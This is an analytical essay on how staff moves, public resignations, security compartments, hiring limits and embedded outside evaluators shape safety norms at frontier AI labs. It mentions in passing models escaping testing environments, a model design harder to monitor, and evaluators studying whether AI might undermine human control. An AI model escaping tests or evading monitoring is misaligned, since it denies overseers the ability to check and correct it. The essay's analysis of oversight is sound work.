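### Resigning in public

Some exits are also a form of voice. Hirschman thought the hippies were trying to influence American society by dropping out of it so conspicuously. Earlier Americans who moved on had mostly stopped caring about the places they left.

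Jacob Coxon worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and decided to leave the industry (BNN Bloomberg, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

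Coxon could make this comparison because he had changed labs, but he addressed it to the public. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of what Coxon said but did not resign. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

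Most earlier criticism of this kind had targeted OpenAI. Hirschman's work on immigrants suggests one possible reason why Anthropic received less. He argued that people who have sacrificed a lot to enter a country put off admitting doubts about it, but speak with unusual force once they can no longer suppress them. Researchers who gave up good jobs to join the lab with the best reputation for safety may react in much the same way. Anthropic may also have given them less to criticise.

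David Robinson resigned from OpenAI less than a month after Coxon's announcement. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic, arguing that the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

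*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. If Robinson is right, a lab could hire many more conscientious people and still be careless as a company.

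凤凰网 quotes one unimpressed reader who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. The request is reasonable because people who are already rich risk less by resigning, so their resignations are weaker evidence of conviction. But wealth doesn't give anyone a reason to invent a danger, and a former employee who still owns shares would lose money if the criticism hurt the company.

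### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks many more people should leave frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an October letter to researchers he had trained or who had built on his work, he argued that the labs' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio admitted that he had once talked himself into believing the risks were remote so that he could keep doing work he loved, and he asked lab employees to reflect honestly on their own position. He also has an interest in their decision, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says it needs more people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

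The case for staying is serious. Bengio himself grants that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who are terrified by the systems they are building but fear that less conscientious people would replace them. People who stay can also speak out, as more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs did in July 2026 when they signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan describes later pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to such concerns, although both companies were also investigating their models' escapes from testing environments.

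Hirschman recognised this dilemma. People who resign from an organisation that endangers everyone remain in danger, unlike customers who stop buying bad bread. They may therefore stay to prevent something worse, and the worse things get, the more important staying seems. This reasoning is flawed because it implies that nothing the organisation does can ever be bad enough to make leaving right. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, saw something similar at Anthropic, where people had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

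Employees could avoid that trap by deciding in advance what would make them leave and telling their managers. This would also make their threat to leave more effective, because the lab would know that its decision affected whether they stayed.

The effect of Bengio's advice depends on how many people follow it. A lab can probably replace one safety researcher within months, perhaps with someone less willing to object. It would struggle to replace most of a safety team, but it might respond by doing less safety work, which would defeat the purpose of leaving. The advice is stronger for people who mainly work on making models more capable, since their departure slows the work they are worried about.

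Benton instead chose the evaluator METR. He thinks a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and he wants to show that outside checks are possible. Anthropic lost an internal critic, but METR gained someone who knows how Anthropic's safety team works. If more people did the same, mobility could strengthen scrutiny of the labs without supplying staff to a competitor.

### Are careful people gathering in a few places?

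Fletcher and Khan argue that people with a background in safety research tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return. They conclude that safety expertise is accumulating outside the largest lab, and that new findings will therefore have little direct effect on OpenAI's models.

Their network of prominent people gives this claim only modest support, because its links show where people worked but not what they believed or why they moved. Some moves fit the claim well, especially Leike's and those of Anthropic's founders, but Lilian Weng's does not. She headed safety systems at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines, and according to Axios, she was returning to OpenAI in 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, had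 previously worked at Anthropic.

Sorting is also hard to detect because engineers in general were moving mostly from OpenAI to Anthropic. If safety researchers moved in the same proportions, a list of their moves would look like sorting even though they were behaving like everyone else. Testing the claim would require comparing their moves with those of similar researchers who work on capabilities.

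Coxon's comparison of the two workforces is some evidence that people with different views joined different labs, although they may also have acquired those views after joining. In his account, Anthropic still entered the race despite having a more worried workforce.

When researchers move to labs where more colleagues share their views, the sorting can help or harm a norm, depending on how much support the norm needs at each lab. Suppose two labs have 100 researchers each, and 60 people between them would object to skipping a safety test. If managers give way once 20 people object, both labs run the test when the objectors are split 30 and 30, but only one does when they are split 50 and 10. If managers hold out until 40 people object, neither lab runs the test under the even split, but one does under the uneven split.

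Some norms do a lot of good even when only one lab follows them. A lab that publishes a good safety method, for example, helps everyone, including competitors that publish nothing. But a joint slowdown fails if any leading lab refuses, so researchers who would argue for one do little to bring it about by gathering at the lab that already favours it.

### New labs founded over safety

Anthropic is the main example of people carrying a norm into a new company. Its founders brought their safety research with them, including Chris Olah's work on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. They also developed Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. On the favourable reading, they could do more for safety by running their own company than by losing arguments at OpenAI, and they set an example for other labs to match.

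On the unfavourable reading, the OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic made the race worse. Fletcher and Khan write that Claude's success accelerated the product race that the founders had partly hoped to moderate. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, had done important work at OpenAI on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. His work guided the development of larger models at both companies.

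Events in 2022 and early 2023 partly support both readings. Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic joined it by releasing Claude the following March. Anthropic's founders had kept to their norm for a while, at some disadvantage to themselves, but they could not make a competitor keep to it.

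A new lab's net effect on a norm depends on how much it influences the other labs. Suppose there are four labs, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of keeping to the norm. The chance that all four do is 41 per cent. Adding a fifth lab with a 95 per cent chance lowers the figure to 39 per cent, even though the new lab is the most careful. If its example raises the other labs' chances to about 81 per cent, the figure returns to 41 per cent. If competition from it lowers their chances to 79 per cent, the figure falls to 37 per cent. Small effects on existing labs can therefore matter more than the new lab's own conduct. Nobody has measured those effects for Anthropic.

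Anyone can also make the argument for founding a safer lab. OpenAI's founders worried about leaving powerful AI to Google, Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI, and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Marks says companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Each company may sincerely believe this about the others, but most of them must be wrong because only one can be the most responsible.

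Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid part of the problem by planning to build a safe system before selling anything. It puts less commercial pressure on competitors because it has no products, but it still has to compete with them for researchers. In 2025 its chief executive left for Meta.

### What growth and money do to a norm

Within a year or two, newcomers can outnumber the people who established a norm. After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). One would expect this from the company's growth. If its research staff grew by 97 per cent a year over that period, at most 9 per cent of today's researchers could have been there at the start, even if nobody had left.

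A simple calculation using Anthropic's and DeepMind's growth rates shows when growth dilutes a norm. Suppose 80 per cent of a lab's staff hold the norm, 30 per cent of recruits already hold it when they arrive, and nobody leaves. Some of the other recruits may adopt it during their first year.

| Growth per year | Other recruits who adopt the norm | Staff who hold the norm after two years |
|---|---|---|
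| 152% | None | 38% |
| 152% | Half | 67% |
| 27% | None | 61% |
| 27% | Half | 74% |

Persuading newcomers makes a difference of 29 percentage points at the fast-growing lab and 13 at the slower one. A fast-growing lab can keep its norms only by teaching them to newcomers or by hiring people who already share them. Anthropic tries to select such people through its culture interviews.

The offers people receive may also affect their attachment to norms. In 2025 some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year, according to Nolan. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence. It is unclear how many of these people were attracted by the start-up's approach to safety, but any who were had to weigh it against the money. Researchers with this much bargaining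 power could also have asked for a change in OpenAI's conduct.

Amodei reportedly worries that people are joining Anthropic for the money. This does not show that the newcomers behave worse, since people who want to be rich can still refuse to falsify a test. Axios found that leading researchers also choose employers for access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical ideas. Some researchers expect AI to take over much of their work and want to earn what they can before it does. They may care less about their reputation in the field because they do not expect to need it for long.

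Marks writes of Anthropic's staff that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" about extinction. This could be because newcomers are less committed, or because senior people know more. But Coxon thought that staff there understood the risks well even after years of very fast growth, which suggests that growth had not diluted the lab's norms much.

### How safety frameworks spread

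Publishing a safety framework is the clearest norm to have spread from lab to lab. No frontier lab had published one by mid-2023, and most had by early 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | The British government asks leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
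| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks and xAI publishes a draft, all around the time of the Paris summit |

Former OpenAI employees helped develop the norm outside the labs, and Anthropic then adopted it. Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, a non-profit evaluation group that later became METR. Its leader, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation.

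There is less evidence that people leaving Anthropic took the idea to other labs. Aleksander Madry, who led the OpenAI team responsible for the Preparedness Framework, was an MIT professor. None of the three people who announced DeepMind's framework had come from Anthropic. Engineers also generally moved to Anthropic, which would not carry its norms elsewhere. Friends at different labs may well have discussed the idea, but OpenAI and DeepMind could read Anthropic's policy without hiring anyone.

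Imitation and government pressure are hard to separate in the first few months, because OpenAI published its framework after both Anthropic's example and the British request. Government pressure better explains the later frameworks, since four companies that had waited more than a year all published within about two weeks, around a deadline they had accepted at a government summit.

A published framework can also become weaker. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a provision protects a careful lab from falling behind, but one lab's weak safeguards could then lead another to loosen its rules.

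The habits that make a framework work are harder to copy than the document. Robinson helped write both the rules and the reports, and still thought the culture was failing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup prevent a single mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. A careful culture may be like tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with others who have it. If no frontier lab has the habits Robinson describes, moving staff between those labs cannot spread them, but hiring experienced people from the nuclear industry might. Relatedly, Fletcher and Khan worry that the field's main assumptions about safety come from one small and culturally similar group.

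### Bad conduct can spread as well

Financial advisers again provide the best evidence that conduct passes between colleagues. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham (2018) studied mergers of advisory firms. People usually choose where they work, so dishonest advisers might end up together without influencing one another. A merger gives advisers new colleagues they did not choose. The researchers compared branches of the same merged firm, where company policies were the same but the new colleagues' records differed.

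Advisers were 37 per cent more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues included someone with a history of it. The effect was stronger between advisers of the same ethnicity, which suggests that it depended on social contact. Every 100 cases of misconduct led to an estimated 59 more through colleagues' influence.

Together with Egan and colleagues' findings on advisers' careers, this suggests how sorting could make an industry worse. Advisers with misconduct records move to more tolerant firms, and their new colleagues then become more likely to commit misconduct. A frontier lab that hired people without asking how they had treated a former employer's secrets might change its existing staff's behaviour in the same way.

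The comparison with financial advisers works better for individual conduct, such as taking files, than for company decisions, such as releasing a model early. An engineer can learn from a colleague that nobody checks personal laptops, but executives decide when to release a model. Licence-and-hire deals are the closest thing AI has to these mergers, because they bring whole teams into contact with people who did not choose to work with them. But AI has no public register of misconduct like the one for advisers, so nobody can yet repeat the test on AI researchers.

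## Can labs limit leaks without silencing warnings?

A lab that wants to keep its techniques from rivals has to restrict the same people who might warn others about its conduct. An engineer who knows how the lab trained a model often also knows whether the lab tested it properly, and could tell a friend about either. Labs can limit what each employee knows, or how quickly employees can move to competitors, but both measures hold back warnings as well as techniques. Labs can also create a separate channel for warnings, for example by giving outside evaluators access.

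### Compartments inside a lab

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for algorithmic insights. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it and should stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What researchers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Very little beyond ordinary precautions such as encryption |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and leavers go through a set exit procedure |
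| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments with codewords and their own confidentiality agreements, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Duties to report relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of publications and social media, screening on the way out of secure rooms |
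| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work on insights, further travel limits, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one of the top compartments |

RAND's researchers do not recommend a particular level. They think many frontier developers may already meet the first two, and they compare level 3 to normal practice in defence contracting. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab works, might need government help and could take years to set up. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, but neither side disputed the drawbacks themselves. For example, AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which is difficult if nobody may belong to two top compartments.

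The RAND study is about protecting techniques, so any effect of these levels on gossip about misconduct is an inference. Fewer people would know about any given breach. If 100 people know that their lab skipped a safety test, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of telling someone outside, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. If compartments cut the number who know to ten, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

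The same arithmetic applies to a secret technique, but a rival needs to hear about it only once, because the rival can test it. People usually need a second source before they will act on an accusation. Compartments cut the chance that at least two people talk from 60 per cent to under 2 per cent, so they could suppress credible warnings far more than they suppress leaks.

The upper levels would also make people warier of talking. Employees who have to report their relationships may see less of friends at rival labs, or stick to harmless subjects. Level 4 includes giving employees slightly different false details to find out who is leaking. Researchers at another lab who heard a false detail could not tell it from a real one, and might become slower to believe the next one they hear.

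Some of the measures could help expose misconduct. Level 4 requires employees to take holidays and rotate duties so that a stand-in can spot anything odd in their work, and a stand-in might spot a faked test as easily as a theft. Labs at level 4 or 5 would also have to keep the whistleblower protection introduced at level 2. A lab could also restrict access to its training methods but let all staff see whether a model had passed the tests in its safety framework. That would help staff spot many breaches, but it would not help much where the secret technique is itself the danger, as critics fear with the design that made OpenAI's Astra harder to monitor.

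### Limits on hiring

Rival labs would lose fewer techniques if they agreed not to recruit one another's researchers, but such agreements are normally illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and this covers agreements between employers not to compete for workers.

In September 2010 the Justice Department settled a case against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to "cold call" one another's employees about jobs. Tessler (2010), in *Tech companies settle DOJ hiring inquiry*, reported that the government saw these promises as possible price-fixing that held down pay. According to the department's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* (2010), the companies had eliminated a significant form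 of competition for highly skilled staff.

The complaint called the agreements illegal per se, as Mondaq explains, which means that a court would not weigh their possible benefits. The companies settled, so no trial tested the claim, but they had to give up any agreement that stopped them from competing for employees. AI labs therefore could not expect to defend a similar pact by arguing that it kept dangerous techniques from spreading. Courts are more lenient towards a hiring restriction that a genuine joint project needs, and a lab may decide on its own not to approach a competitor's staff.

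In a later case, the Department of Justice alleged that Lucasfilm and Pixar had also agreed to notify each other of job offers and not to raise an offer after making it. Advance notice would be especially bad for warnings about AI, because a lab would learn that an unhappy researcher was leaving before that person had secured a new job, and could use the time to apply pressure.

During a paid waiting period between jobs, like the six to twelve months that DeepMind has reportedly imposed on some staff, knowledge of techniques and knowledge of a lab's conduct go out of date at different speeds. If a researcher leaves a lab whose methods are eight months ahead of a competitor's, and the competitor keeps improving at its usual pace, a six-month wait uses up most of that lead and an eight-month wait all of it. What the researcher knows about whether the old lab's executives keep their word would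 still be almost as useful as before, but a warning about a model due out a month after the researcher left would arrive far too late.

The wait delays only the new job, so people on paid leave can still have dinner with friends at a rival lab, though they have reason to be careful while their old employer is still paying them. In California, where non-compete clauses are void, a lab would probably have to persuade departing staff to wait. If several labs agreed on a common waiting period, competition authorities might well object for the reasons they gave in 2010.

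### What labs tell one another formally

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that rival labs can share some safety information without staff moving between them. In June and July 2025, they ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards switched off. Each learned how the other's models behaved, but not how the other had trained them. Each then published its own findings, so neither depended on the other to report a bad result.

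According to an unofficial summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, no model showed egregious misalignment. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) cooperated with misuse more readily than comparable Claude models, but OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Anthropic published this result even though it favoured a competitor, which makes its criticisms of the other three models more believable. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that such tests work better when organisations compare notes, because no single team can think of every useful scenario.

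The exercise did not show whether either company had kept its promises, since a lab can skip a required test on a model that later does well in a rival's tests. Either company could also decline to take part again.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, offers a more regular channel. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Members learn only what other members choose to report, and the public sees only what the Forum decides to publish. This arrangement works well for sharing newly discovered ways of misusing models, which every member wants to know about, but poorly for exposing misconduct, because a lab that had broken a commitment would have to report itself to its competitors.

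### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators can check a company's conduct as well as its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The company therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Since October, six METR employees have worked at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

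OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of these agreements.

| Evaluator and lab | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish | What the lab can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Its risk assessments | Non-public information, but METR can disclose that redactions occurred and whether they mattered |
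| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for six people over four months | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information, but a board committee receives the full version |

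Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion.

METR's first results from Anthropic came out on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Researchers at every other lab could read this without knowing anyone at Anthropic, and the review gave them no information about how to build a better model.

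METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

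METR had fewer such problems earlier in the year, when it studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report points out. The subject probably explains the difference, since an account of how an agent misbehaved is little help to a competitor, whereas evidence of how AI speeds up a lab's research may show it what to try next.

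Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so evaluators cannot check a lab against an agreed standard. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Readers who might have interpreted it differently have to rely on METR's interpretation.

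OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a problem with one of those would reach the board's safety committee but not researchers at other labs. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a broken promise.

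The tightest limits are on conversations with staff, the part of an evaluation that most resembles gossip. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

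According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against false rumours, and Apollo can disclose that the company declined to confirm something. But if an employee's only evidence is an undocumented conversation with a manager, OpenAI must agree before the public can hear it.

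Evaluators can also become a source of leaks because they learn secrets from several labs. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

### Evaluators from the same community

Formal channels do not make personal ties unnecessary, because many evaluators come from the labs' own social world. METR's leader, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Benton joined METR from Anthropic's safety team. Mikita Balesni, who helped found Apollo Research, moved the other way and took a job at OpenAI.

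Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because of its staff's ties to AI companies. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of these companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if the same standard applied to it. He adds that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

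The lack of authority seems the more serious objection. Stricter rules about friendships would exclude many of the people who understand how frontier labs work, and METR's ties did not stop it from publishing an awkward finding about Anthropic's warning threshold. But one finding is weak evidence, and outsiders cannot know what a friendlier or more hostile evaluator would have written. Future jobs may be a bigger temptation than friendships, because evaluators who hope to work at a lab have a reason not to offend it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods for its assessors. Long cool-off periods would reduce that temptation, but they would also make evaluation less attractive to people with the right skills.

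Personal ties also help evaluators do their work. A team of six cannot read everything at a company with thousands of employees, so it needs some of them to suggest where to look, and they are more likely to do that for someone they already trust. Evaluators therefore still rely on gossip, but they can check it against records that a friend at a rival lab would never see, and publish the result under their own name.

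The Hugging Face investigation depended on one such person, Tomek Korbak, who was METR's contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report on the attack in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini reports that after OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, the three warned that the company might use their firings to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what auditors could see. OpenAI kept METR as an assessor, and no public evidence connects the limits it announced in November to the dismissals. OpenAI can easily appoint another contact, but that person will know what happened to Korbak.
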